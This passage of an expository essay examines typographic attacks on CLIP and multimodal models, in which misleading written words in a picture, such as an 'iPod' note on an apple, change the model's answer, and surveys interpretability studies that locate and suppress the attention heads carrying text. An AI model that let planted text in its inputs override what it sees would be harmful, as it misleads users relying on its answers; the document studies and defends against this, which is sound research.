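With the handwritten notes, inspection removed between half and two-thirds of the errors for three models but nearly doubled them for LLaVA-OneVision. With the composed text, it helped little and made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Across all the pictures, more than half of which had composed text, inspection corrected 19–29% of the errors that the writing had caused, but it also made 2–13% of the previously correct answers wrong.

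So a better question left 71–81% of those errors in place. Lu and colleagues corrected 68–75% of the errors by editing the picture, and made about 1% of the right answers wrong. They replaced the suspicious text with words unrelated to the question or the scene, and accepted a new answer only if two different replacements produced it.

The meaning of the text misled the models. On a sample of 600 pictures, two models averaged 57% accuracy with the misleading text. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font raised accuracy only to 65%, while deleting the text or changing what it said raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% for the original pictures. Words that were irrelevant to the question had little influence, even if they described something else in the scene. A sensible reader would treat such words the same way, and this result counts against the idea that these models simply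 repeat whatever text they find.

The two models also answered questions about 1,810 pictures in a few words, without a list of options. This test comes closest to letting CLIP describe the apple freely. Replacing the misleading text with irrelevant words raised the models' accuracy by 8.4 and 6.0 points, so misleading text still causes some errors without a forced choice.

CLIP's defenders are largely right about how the stronger models handle a plain note beside an ordinary object. When asked to name the object, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini did so correctly in 97% and 99% of the photographs. Smaller models did worse, with error rates from 7% for LLaVA-OneVision to about 60% for an 8B version of LLaVA built on Llama 3. Text composed for the particular picture misled all four models in *QuISE* much more often. Some of that text might also mislead a person if the object is hard to identify by sight.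 But GPT-4.1 mini was only 55% accurate on those pictures, so its near-perfect score with the notes is not evidence that it can generally ignore writing when asked about the object.

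## What makes a feature abstract

Most of the experiments so far measured CLIP's answers, but OpenAI's charge of a "fallacy of abstraction" was also about the inside of the model. In the upper layers of the image encoder, Goh and colleagues had found what they called multimodal neurons, each of which responds to photographs, drawings and written names of one subject. OpenAI's leading example was a "Spider-Man" neuron, which responds to spiders, to the superhero in costume or in a comic, and to an image of the word "spider". For contrast, Goh and colleagues showed a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

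The finance neuron, which helped cause CLIP to misclassify a poodle as a piggy bank, has a similar range and also responds to the written words "price" and "cheap". We need to know what abstraction is and how abstract these neurons are before we blame abstraction for CLIP's errors.

### The Halle Berry cell

OpenAI compared the neurons in its model with cells in the human brain. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes recordings from eight epilepsy patients. Doctors had implanted electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where the seizures began. In each session, the patient looked at about 90 pictures, each shown six times for one second at a time.

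One cell in a patient's hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the written words "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other people in that role, so it wasn't simply responding to the costume. A face and a string of letters look nothing alike, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that their data were compatible with an abstract representation of the person's identity.

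Such cells were a small minority of the 993 units recorded, where a unit is one neuron or a few neurons that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. Only eight responded to both pictures of a subject and its written name, but not to other names. A later experiment, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found a higher share. Of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching written name. Researchers call units of this kind concept cells.

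One of the 2005 cases shows how hard it is to say what a unit tracks. The unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. It may have tracked the patient's belief about which building it was, or the resemblance that misled the patient.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that any cell stands for one person alone, because some units responded to more than one individual and half an hour of pictures covers only a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that a cell famous for responding to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they did find a *Friends* neuron that fires for her.

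### Topic features

Goh and colleagues worried that the term "concept neurons" would encourage people to overinterpret CLIP's neurons, and preferred to think of each one as something like the visual version of a topic feature. A finance feature in a language model, for example, might be high for "mortgage", "coin" and "invoice", because those words occur in similar texts. A high value shows that a text is about finance, but not which of these things it mentions. Similarly, a high value of CLIP's finance neuron shows that a picture has something to do with money, but not that it contains a piggy bank.

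Goh and colleagues studied a Donald Trump neuron most closely, collecting about 650 images and sorting them by hand. The neuron responded most strongly to Trump himself, including caricatures, and more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Over 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The researchers described such a neuron as a landscape of associations with the person as the tallest peak.

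How strongly a neuron responds is therefore informative, not just what it responds to. A very strong response from the Trump neuron is fairly good evidence that the subject is Trump, while a moderate one might come from a picture of an associate. Strength is less informative when writing triggers a strong response, as the dollar signs evidently did with the finance neuron.

### Three tests of abstraction

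An abstract feature responds to a subject across different forms of presentation because those forms share a meaning. Three tests check for this kind of abstraction. The test of form is whether the feature still responds when the subject appears in another form, such as a drawing instead of a photograph. The test of meaning is whether the feature responds to what a word means or how it is spelled, so a feature for spiders should respond more to "tarantula" than to "spicier". The test of separation is whether the system can still tell a thing from its name when the task depends on the difference.

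A feature can tolerate some changes of form without responding to meaning. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP's neuron for the letters "-ing" responds to text in different sizes and even to rotated text. But its response depends roughly on how many letters one would have to change to get the string it detects, and not at all on what the text means.

The test of separation applies to the whole system. A neuron that responds equally to a spider and to the word "spider" does well on the test of form, but for the same reason its output can't show which of them is in the picture. Other neurons have to distinguish the two. Criticizing the first neuron for not doing so amounts to asking for a less abstract feature.

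### Buckner's account

Philosophers have long disagreed about how people form general ideas from particular examples. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. He and David Hume held that we reason with particular triangles and let them stand for the rest. Their account doesn't explain how we choose suitable examples or know which of their properties to ignore.

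In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that convolutional neural networks, a kind of image network that includes the CLIP model Goh and colleagues examined, show how Locke could have been right about general ideas. The general idea of a triangle can be a region in a space of possible representations, rather than a picture. The network brings different triangles close together in this space and moves squares further away. Buckner calls this process, which takes many small steps, transformational abstraction.

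Each step combines two operations. Filters each detect one version of a feature, such as an edge at a certain angle. A pooling unit then takes the outputs of several filters and passes on only the largest. Suppose three filters for edges at different angles give 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The pooling unit passes on 0.9. If someone rotates the picture and the filters now give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the pooling unit still passes on 0.9. The next layer can therefore detect corners without handling every possible angle of every edge. After many layers, the representation of a cat seen from the front can be closer to that of a cat seen from behind than to that of a dog seen from the front, although comparing the pixels would give the opposite result.

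Computer-vision researchers call differences in things like size, position and angle "nuisance variation", because they make an object harder to recognise without changing what it is. Buckner uses this idea to define abstraction as a matter of degree. One way of representing things is more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it better tolerates the variation that those tasks require a system to overcome.

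Buckner defines abstraction relative to a task, which matters a great deal for CLIP. When the task is to match pictures with captions, a photograph of a spider and a poster with the word "spider" on it may both deserve a caption about spiders, so the difference between them is largely a nuisance. When the task is to name objects, that difference determines the answer. By Buckner's definition, a representation that ignores it may be more abstract for captioning but not for naming objects, because it has lost information needed to name them.

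Abstraction also need not remove the details it allows to vary. Buckner cites a 2016 analysis by Hong and colleagues, who found that information about properties such as an object's position was most accessible in the deepest layers of trained networks, even though pooling discards information at every step. His explanation is that a network can represent any property of an object more easily once it has represented the object itself. A deep layer could likewise group spiders with the word "spider" while placing the animals and the word in different parts of the group.

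Buckner's definition covers multimodal neurons, but his mechanism, pooling over nearby versions of an edge, does not fully explain how CLIP learned them. No amount of rotating or enlarging turns a photograph of a spider into the word "spider". Convention links the animal to its English name, so a network has to learn the link from examples in which the two appear together.

### Meaning and spelling

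Goh and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image encoder groups words by meaning. They turned English words into images, ran them through the encoder, and subtracted the average output over 10,000 words to remove what all the images share, such as black letters on a white background. The resulting vectors are image-based word embeddings, which come from the image encoder alone.

In CLIP, the nearest neighbours of "France" were French, Francis, Paris, Les, Des, Sans, Le, Pairs, Notre and Et. French and Paris are related to France in meaning. "Francis" looks like "France", and "Pairs" is "Paris" with two letters swapped. The other six are common French words, which share a topic with "France" but aren't similar to it in meaning or spelling. In an older set of embeddings trained on text, the nearest neighbours of "France" were other European countries, such as Austria and Belgium, which are the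 same kind of thing as France rather than things that are French.

"Xbox" gave a similar mixture. Its neighbours included Nintendo and Playstation, but also Box and Lightbox.

Goh and colleagues also tried arithmetic with the vectors. If the vectors represent meaning, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should give something close to "queen". They report that this works in some cases if they first mask the neurons that respond to letter patterns. "King" ends in "-ing", which may be why masking helps. The result shows that the vectors contain relations of meaning, but that spelling is mixed in strongly enough to hide them. They gave no success rate, so the examples they report may be unusually good.

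*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test, which put 1,481 real words and 80 invented ones on the same 96 photographs. The researchers subtracted the effect of a scrambled patch in the same place to isolate the effect of the lettering. They then checked whether a word's partner, such as its synonym, was among its ten nearest neighbours out of 1,560 candidates. Guessing would succeed about 0.6% of the time. CLIP-B is a small CLIP model, and the two DINOv3 models learned from images without captions.

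| Partner among the ten nearest | CLIP-B | DINOv3-H | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural or base word (such as road–roads or disappear–appear) | 98.7% | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Unrelated word one letter away | 85.3% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Capital of the country | 55.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Synonym | 20.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

CLIP-B placed synonyms among a word's ten nearest neighbours about 30 times as often as guessing would, so its image encoder does more than compare letters. But it placed words that differed by one letter there four times as often as synonyms. The nearest neighbours of "porsche" were porch, perch and epoch. It did much better with "germany", for which it gave Berlin, Austria and Poland. The same list of ten can include both similar spellings and synonyms, so the two rates can overlap.

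CLIP-B's better result with capitals than with synonyms fits the idea of topic features, since "Germany" and "Berlin" often come up together even though they mean different things. The gap may also have other causes, since an ordinary word such as "torch" has several meanings, while a country's name usually has one. Gjølbye and colleagues checked whether shared letters explained the result with capitals and found that they did not, because countries and their capitals had about as many letters in common as random pairs of similar length.

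A sufficiently large model can apparently learn some relations between words from the pictures in which they appear. The DINOv3 models were trained without captions, yet the two largest placed "ferrari" closest to "porsche". The smallest DINOv3 model in the study found none of the capitals. OpenAI's neurons are therefore less specific to caption training than they seemed in 2021, although CLIP-B was still the best of these models at synonyms.

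*Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) also tested spelling. For 90 kinds of object, it compared photographs with an image of the right word and an image of an unrelated word one letter away, such as "house" for "horse". In the early and middle layers of a large CLIP-type model, the two words were about equally similar to the photograph. The right word was clearly more similar only in the deepest layers. This fits Buckner's view that a network builds up abstraction gradually.

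Karki and colleagues made the comparison partly to check that the model had not just learned that horses and the word "horse" occur together. The comparison can't rule that out, because a model that had learned only that association would also prefer "horse" to "house". It does show that similar spelling is not enough to produce the match.

Some of the best evidence that CLIP's neurons can respond to meaning comes from words in different languages. Goh and colleagues describe a "positivity" neuron that responds to images of "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", whose spellings have little in common. The same neuron responds to congratulations in several languages, including the Indonesian "Selamat". Thanking someone is different from congratulating them, so the neuron again seems to respond to a topic more than to a precise concept.

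The researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It recognised Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts and activated neurons for the corresponding regions, but that didn't require reading the words. This failure limits how widely CLIP's neurons abstract, though they may still abstract from words CLIP can read. OpenAI had also filtered the training data to be in English, and the researchers may have missed examples.

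### Telling a thing from its name

The human recordings suggest how a system can group a thing with its name and still tell them apart. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented six patients with three pictures of each person, along with the person's name in writing and in a sound recording. They repeated each of these 30 times, compared with six in the 2005 study, so they could compare the responses more carefully.

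When a cell responded to two pictures of the same person, the strength of its responses differed reliably in only 20% of cases and their timing in 8%. When it responded to a picture and the written name, the strength differed in 35% of cases and the timing in 44%. Combining their results with earlier work, Rey and colleagues estimated that two pictures of one person activate sets of cells that overlap by about 80%, while a picture and the written name overlap by about 40%. For pictures of two closely associated people, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton, the overlap was about 4%, and for unrelated people it was under 1%.

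A 40% overlap is enough to connect the name with the person, but it still leaves a difference between reading about Bill Clinton and seeing him. The estimates come from small samples from a few patients, but they show that even a brain with concept cells doesn't have to treat a name and a face as interchangeable. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, concept cells disregard sensory details to represent meaning. Rey and colleagues propose that other parts of the brain store those details.

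The results on separation are mixed for CLIP. In the earlier experiments, better captions and attached language models often recovered the object, so the image encoder must preserve much of the information about it. But when a colour word didn't match its ink, Teker and colleagues found that CLIP's image vector was closer to the name of the written colour than to that of the ink in 87 of 90 cases. Lemesle and colleagues concluded that the encoder represents a word and a picture of the same thing differently. This is encouraging for separation, but it also suggests that the vector as a whole depends more on whether a thing appears as a word or a picture than the best single neurons do.

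### Is abstraction at fault?

OpenAI wrote that CLIP's neurons generalise "across the literal and the iconic", and suspected that the model sometimes "over-abstracts" common patterns. Read literally, this means that CLIP abstracts too much and discards the difference between a thing and its name. A good argument for this is that captions seldom state whether their subject was present in the picture or only written there, so training does little to make the encoder distinguish the two. As one would then expect, a classifier that relies on the finance neuron can't distinguish a high value caused by a china pig from one caused by three dollar signs. The sparse probe used only about three neurons per category, so it had almost nothing else to rely on.

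But what holds for a neuron may not hold for the whole vector. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, yet OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and supposed that the information was spread over many neurons in some more complicated way. The difference between objects and writing could be stored like that too. At the end of the encoder, probes in *Dyslexify* identified the word added to a picture more than 99% of the time, but that alone doesn't show that the vector marks the word as writing.

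One can also argue the opposite, that CLIP abstracts too little and has learned associations instead of concepts. Someone with the concept of a piggy bank knows that a price tag isn't one, although both relate to money. The dollar signs that fooled the probe don't name a piggy bank, and "meow" doesn't name a cat. The Spider-Man neuron groups spiders with a man in a costume. Some associations also reflect prejudice in material on the web. In the image-based word embeddings, the closest word to "Terrorist" that did not contain "terror" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. A system that represented what the words mean would not place those two close together.

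This argument describes CLIP's neurons well, but the comparison with people weakens it as an explanation of the errors. Human concept cells also respond to associated people, as when one fired for both Aniston and Kudrow, but people don't usually confuse the two actresses. An association in one neuron doesn't cause an error if the rest of the system can correct it. CLIP often does this with ordinary photographs, most of which its linear probe classified correctly before anyone added text.

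The remaining possibility is that the features are sound and the classifier uses them incorrectly. A library's subject heading "Spiders" might cover field guides, children's stories and a history of horror films. The heading is useful for finding books, even though some of them contain no information about real spiders. Similarly, it is reasonable for CLIP's finance neuron to respond to dollar signs, because a picture with dollar signs on it probably has something to do with money. If there is a mistake, it is in using a probe to classify the picture as a piggy bank because this neuron is active. Piggy banks activate the neuron, but so do other pictures related to money, so its activity alone doesn't show that a piggy bank is likely.

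I find this the most convincing account of the piggy bank, and it matches Goh and colleagues' description of the neurons as topic features. But it does not fully defend CLIP, because using a topic feature to identify objects is a misuse only if the model offers something better for that purpose. If nothing else in CLIP's vector separated writing from objects, every classifier built on the vector would have to rely on topic features, and OpenAI's complaint about abstraction would be right.

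The apple also differs from the piggy bank. The label "iPod" is the actual name of the category, so we don't need a loose association between topics to explain the answer. The important question is whether CLIP represents the written name separately from the visible fruit, and we can't tell this from the responses of single neurons.

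## Whether reading and seeing are separate inside CLIP

Saying that CLIP weighs evidence suggests that one part of the network computes something like "the word here is iPod", another part computes something like "this looks like an apple", and CLIP then combines them. If the network never computes the two separately, "confusion" is a better description, because CLIP has no separate evidence from the word and the fruit to weigh.

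The AutoGluon figures illustrate what it would mean for reading and seeing to be separate inside CLIP. The odds for the bare apple were 795 to 1 in favour of "Granny Smith" over "iPod". Taking natural logarithms, which lets us add effects instead of multiplying odds, turns this into 6.7. The note moved the log odds by 10.4 towards "iPod", leaving 3.7 in favour of "iPod", or 40 to 1. We can calculate the note's effect by comparing two photographs, but CLIP receives only the one with the note. If reading and seeing are separate, some parts of CLIP should respond to that photograph by contributing about 6.7 towards "Granny Smith" while others contribute about 10.4 towards "iPod".

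The design of recent CLIP models allows this. Most of them use a vision transformer as their image encoder. It cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch by a vector, or token. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole picture, and CLIP computes the image's vector from it. In each layer, components known as attention heads copy information between tokens. Each head gives every token a weight and passes on the weighted average. Another component, the MLP, then processes each token by itself. Every component adds its output to a running total, so the final class token is a sum of contributions, and the score of a caption is roughly a sum too. (It is only roughly a sum because CLIP rescales the total and later components react to what earlier ones have added.)

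Finding that CLIP cleanly separates reading from seeing would not settle whether "iPod" was a reasonable answer. A forecaster could keep barometer readings and horoscopes in separate columns and still weigh them badly by treating them as equals. Conversely, a large enough table of precomputed odds could give excellent answers without separating anything. The experiments on CLIP's internals can still show whether "weighing" is an apt description of its process.

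### Reading and seeing in the final vector

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) first tested the image encoder without the text encoder. They made a picture of each ImageNet category's name on a white background, and checked which of these pictures the image encoder placed closest to a given photograph. The closest word was correct for 10.58% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 names. For a collection of scenes in 365 categories, it was correct for 15.58%, compared with 0.27% for guessing. (The paper prints the two guessing rates swapped.) With typed names and the text encoder, the same model classified 56.72% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. So CLIP's vectors for a photograph of a playground and a picture of the word "playground" have something in common, but much less than its vectors for the photograph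 and the typed word.

They then tested whether CLIP can read unfamiliar strings of letters. Given a picture of a string, the model had to pick the matching text from 20,000 options. It was correct for 76.38% of real words and 61.77% of random strings such as "vfnpcd". Those random strings were probably not in CLIP's training data, so it can identify letters that have no meaning. This separates spelling from meaning, but it doesn't show whether CLIP separates writing from objects.

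Materzyńska and colleagues trained two projections to separate writing from objects. A projection keeps some of the directions in CLIP's 512-number vector and discards the rest. They trained the "learn to spell" projection to match pictures of words with typed words, and the "forget to spell" projection to match photographs with their categories while ignoring any words printed on them. A penalty on the size of I − WWᵀ, where W is the projection matrix, keeps the chosen directions at right angles to one another. This makes the projection select from CLIP's vector instead of stretching it. Without the penalty, the "forget to spell" projection classified only 13% of ordinary photographs correctly.

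| Task | Full vector | "Learn to spell" (64 numbers) | "Forget to spell" (256 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to category | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Photograph with an added word to category | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Picture of a real word to typed word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Picture of a nonsense string to typed string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

CLIP read better after the researchers discarded seven-eighths of its vector, which suggests that the discarded part had been interfering with reading. They also took 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading notes. The "forget to spell" projection raised accuracy on these photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%, although they had trained it only on computer-generated text.

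These results are good evidence that the final vector stores writing and objects in largely different directions, but they don't show that the directions are entirely different. The penalty makes the directions within each projection perpendicular, but nothing in the training makes the two projections perpendicular to each other. The projection trained to forget spelling also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by six points. A later comparison found a larger drop, from 61.6% to 49.5% on average across ten ordinary image collections.

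That comparison comes from *CLIP in Mirror*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues found a way to separate writing from objects without training anything. A dog in a mirror still looks like a dog, but most words become nonsense. CLIP's vectors for an ordinary image and its mirror image had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, which fell to 0.82 when the image had a word on it. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted the numbers in each image's vector by whether flipping the image changed their sign. About 7% changed sign in ordinary images and 24% in images with added words.

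With only the numbers that changed sign, CLIP identified 61% of the added words in real photographs but only 2% of the objects in ordinary ones. With only the other numbers, it identified 62% of the objects, as many as with the whole vector, but it still read 23% of the words, compared with 36% for the whole vector. So the numbers most sensitive to writing contain almost no information about objects, but the rest still contain some about writing. A refined version of the method reduced word reading to 5%, but it mixes in the vector of the mirrored picture, where most words were already illegible, so it reveals less about the original vector. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two kinds of information.

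### Heads that carry text to the class token

A separation in the final vector could have arisen at the last step. To find out where CLIP's reading happens, *Dyslexify* trained linear probes on the class token at every layer of five OpenCLIP models, one set to identify the object in a picture and another to identify a word printed on it. Accuracy for objects rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy for words stayed low through the first half of the network and then rose abruptly.

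The researchers suspected that a few attention heads were delivering the words. They took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them, printed text along the bottom, and measured where each head's attention went when it passed information from the patches to the class token. A head's typographic attention score is the share of this attention that falls on the patches with text:

score = attention to text patches / attention to all patches

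A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The probes' accuracy for words began to climb just after these heads.

One of these heads, in the smallest model, also gave more attention to the patches when a picture contained text. Without text, it mostly directed the class token's attention back to the class token itself, which adds little information about the picture. For ordinary photographs, the amount of attention to the patches fell into two clusters, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in the higher one. This is roughly how one would expect a separate reading component to behave.

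Attention alone doesn't prove that a head causes errors, so the researchers switched heads off one by one in order of score. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full point. A switched-off head adds nothing to the class token, but the patches still exchange information as before. The procedure selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest.

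Switching off the heads raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading words, and by 9 to 31 points on the photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues had collected. The researchers also adjusted the heads gradually. The more the class token attended to itself rather than to the patches in these heads, the less often the added word determined the answer.

Blurring the text in a picture removes the word before CLIP receives it, which makes it a useful comparison for switching off the heads. On ImageNet pictures with added words, blurring raised accuracy by 19 to 33 points. Switching off the heads achieved 67% to 92% of that gain, depending on the model. A small group of heads therefore accounts for most of the damage that blurring could undo, but other parts of the network must also carry some of the text.

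### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A head can attend to the patch with the word on it and pass on the colour of the paper. To find out what a head or layer passes on, researchers have to interpret its activations, and a sparse autoencoder is one tool for doing this. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̄ = W_dec z + b_dec

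Here z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is present, σ is a function that sets many of these strengths to zero, and x̄ is the reconstruction of x. Training lowers the sum

|x − x̄|² + λ(|z(1)| + |z(2)| + …)

so the reconstruction has to be accurate and the total strength of the entries has to be small. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the K strongest entries. No one tells the autoencoder what the entries should mean. Researchers find that out afterwards, by looking at the images in which an entry is strongest.

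Suppose that a layer outputs only two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, fur (1, 0), writing (0, 1) and wheels (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 times fur plus 4 times writing, for a total strength of 7. They also equal 5 times wheels, for a total strength of 5. The autoencoder will use wheels because the total is lower. This is the right choice if wheels are common and furry things with writing on them are rare, but it would misdescribe a cat with a label. The dictionary describes the activations compactly, but its description may not match how the network uses them.

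In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and suppressed selected features while the model ran. This made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks, and they describe the result as state of the art at the time. Suppression worked best in the middle layers, whereas *Dyslexify* found that information about the words reaches the class token in the second half of the network. These findings can both be right if the patches already contain that information before the attention heads copy it to the class token.

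A layer's output, however, is the sum of its heads' outputs, so an entry in a dictionary for the whole layer may combine information about the writing from one head with information about the rest of the image from another. Even if suppressing the entry improves the answers, that doesn't show which head carried the information about the writing.

### A dictionary for each head

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, gave each head in the last fifth of the layers its own dictionary, trained on ImageNet photographs without the labels. Each head has its own encoder, so each entry in its dictionary depends on that head alone. A shared decoder then uses all the entries to predict what the heads together add to the token. When they instead trained an ordinary dictionary of equal size on all the heads at once, the leading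 head accounted for only 10–14% of a typical entry, barely more than if the entries had ignored the division into heads.

They then needed a way to recognise reading heads without inspecting thousands of entries. The Clarity Score measures how alike the images are that activate an entry. For N images with CLIP vectors v(1) to v(N), it is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

CS = [sum of cos(v(i), v(j)) over all i ≠ j] / [N(N − 1)]

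An entry that responds to Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while one that responds to the lettering "Tamron" or "Tabor" scores low because those words can appear on a camera lens, a poster or a shopfront. Among the clear-cut examples that Liu and colleagues picked from the smallest model, two entries for objects scored 0.70 and 0.72, and two for writing scored 0.23 and 0.27. A head's score is the average of its entries' scores, and a head with a low score is probably a reading head.

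The Text Attribution Score asks more directly whether writing activates an entry. Liu and colleagues shrank each picture by a fifth in one direction and printed a word in the space. For each patch j they then calculated how much extra attention to that patch would strengthen the entry:

attribution(j) = a(j) × (g(j) − b)

Here a(j) is the attention the patch receives, g(j) is how well its content matches the entry, and b is the average match, weighted by attention. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch of lettering with a match of 4 and a patch of fur with a match of 0. Then b is 2, and the attributions are +1 for the lettering and −1 for the fur. The score ignores negative values and compares the average for patches with text, T, with the average for the other patches, O:

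normalised score = T / (T + O)

It is 1 in this example, and would be 0.5 for an entry that drew equally on both kinds of patch.

Liu and colleagues call a head lexical if its Text Attribution Score is well above the average for its layer, or if its Clarity Score is more than one standard deviation below the layer average. Heads at the other end are semantic, meaning their entries mostly respond to objects. Many heads fall in between and are left unassigned, so the study doesn't divide CLIP into a reading half and a seeing half. A relative cut-off like this would also pick out a few heads in almost any layer, even if every head in it did a similar mixture of reading and seeing.

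The two scores agree well enough to make that unlikely. They come from different measurements, yet in all 29 late layers examined, heads that look lexical by one score tend to look lexical by the other. In early layers the scores are almost unrelated. However, the Clarity Score rests on an odd assumption for a study of typographic attacks, which is that CLIP's own vectors don't group images by the words in them. When Liu and colleagues scored pictures on which they had printed only five different words, the Clarity Score in one large model no longer predicted which heads mattered. It recovered when they compared the same images using DINOv2, a model trained without captions. The score works on ordinary photographs because the writing in them varies so much.

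Liu and colleagues then stopped the lexical heads from passing anything from the patches to the class token. The table gives five models' average accuracy in naming objects, including Liu and colleagues' rerun of *Dyslexify*. PAINT contains 110 photographs of objects with misleading notes, and Disentangling is the set from Materzyńska and colleagues.

| Method of choosing heads | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
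|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads suppressed | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The gains are large, and the average loss on ordinary photographs is at most one point, although the largest model lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score selection. Suppressing twenty random sets of late heads per model, each the same size as the selected set, changed results on a further set of attacked ImageNet pictures by an average of −5 to +8 points, while suppressing the Clarity Score selection gained 13 to 23. The random sets also did much more harm on ordinary photographs. For the largest model, though, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected one.

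The dictionaries matter less than one might expect. In July, the same group had published a version without them, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the dictionary entries with random directions in each head's output and scores the heads by almost the same attribution formula. Most random directions have no particular meaning, but averaging over many of them still showed which heads were passing on text. Suppressing the chosen heads raised the five models' average accuracy on RTA-100 from 55% to 72% and reduced the share of pictures for which they answered with the written word from 38% to 17%.

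Random directions defended CLIP about as well as trained dictionaries did. Liu and colleagues later confirmed in two models that a direct calculation with no dictionary ranks the heads at least as well as their Text Attribution Score. The Clarity Score does need dictionaries, and it lost much of its accuracy without a separate one for each head. The defence's success is therefore evidence that certain heads carry text, but not that CLIP itself uses the dictionary entries as its units for representing words.

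### From separation to weighing

If CLIP names the apple correctly once the reading heads are off, information about the apple must have reached the class token by another route. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the word erased or replaced this information inside the network. It also answers part of OpenAI's complaint, because an encoder that represented a thing and its name the same way throughout would not have separate heads to switch off.

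The suppression experiments show that CLIP can lose much of its ability to read and still recognise objects, but the researchers did not suppress the semantic heads to see whether reading survived. If it had, the evidence for separate routes would be stronger, since neurologists are more confident that two abilities are separate when one patient has lost only the first and another only the second. The projections and the mirror experiment do provide evidence in both directions, but they concern only the final vector.

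These results do not show that CLIP weighs the word well, because they would be the same if the reading heads always added a fixed large amount in favour of whatever the word named. Weighing it well would mean relying on the word "iPod" on a closed box and discounting it on an apple. The network would have to adjust the influence of the writing to how informative it was, or at least give it a strength that suited the pictures it was likely to be given.

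Turning the heads off doesn't teach CLIP to weigh evidence either, because it removes the help of a true label along with the harm of a false one. Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output is larger than usual for pictures without text. This kept most of the gains and reduced the average drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs to 0.2 or 0.3 points. But the size of a head's output doesn't depend on whether the label is true, so an accurate "apple" sticker on an apple could also trigger the suppression.

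To test whether CLIP weighs the word against the object, researchers could make the apple gradually harder to see, leave the note unchanged, and record how much the reading heads and the other heads each add to the scores for "Granny Smith" and "iPod". If the reading heads always added the same amount, CLIP would be adding up evidence without adjusting for its quality. If they added less when the object was clearly visible and contradicted the word, that would be better evidence that CLIP weighs the two. Lemesle and colleagues found that words change CLIP's answer more often when its classification of the picture is uncertain. This fits both possibilities, since a fixed addition has more effect when the other scores are close.

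The separation is also much less useful to a generative model. The language model in such a system usually receives the patch tokens, and *Dyslexify* leaves the writing in those tokens untouched. For generative models, Liu and colleagues therefore set the whole output of the chosen heads to zero. On multiple-choice questions about pictures, misleading text lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B from 95% to 51%, and suppressing the heads raised it to only 52%. Suppressing a random set of heads worked just as well on these questions. Qwen3-VL gained about two points and InternVL3.5 gained nothing. Writing seems to reach CLIP's class token mainly through the heads found there, but a system that doesn't depend on that token can get the text another way.

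### Letters, meanings or both

"Reading" could mean recognising the letters i-P-o-d or connecting them with music players. Suppressing the heads might remove either ability or both, and which it removes affects how we should describe the remaining features.

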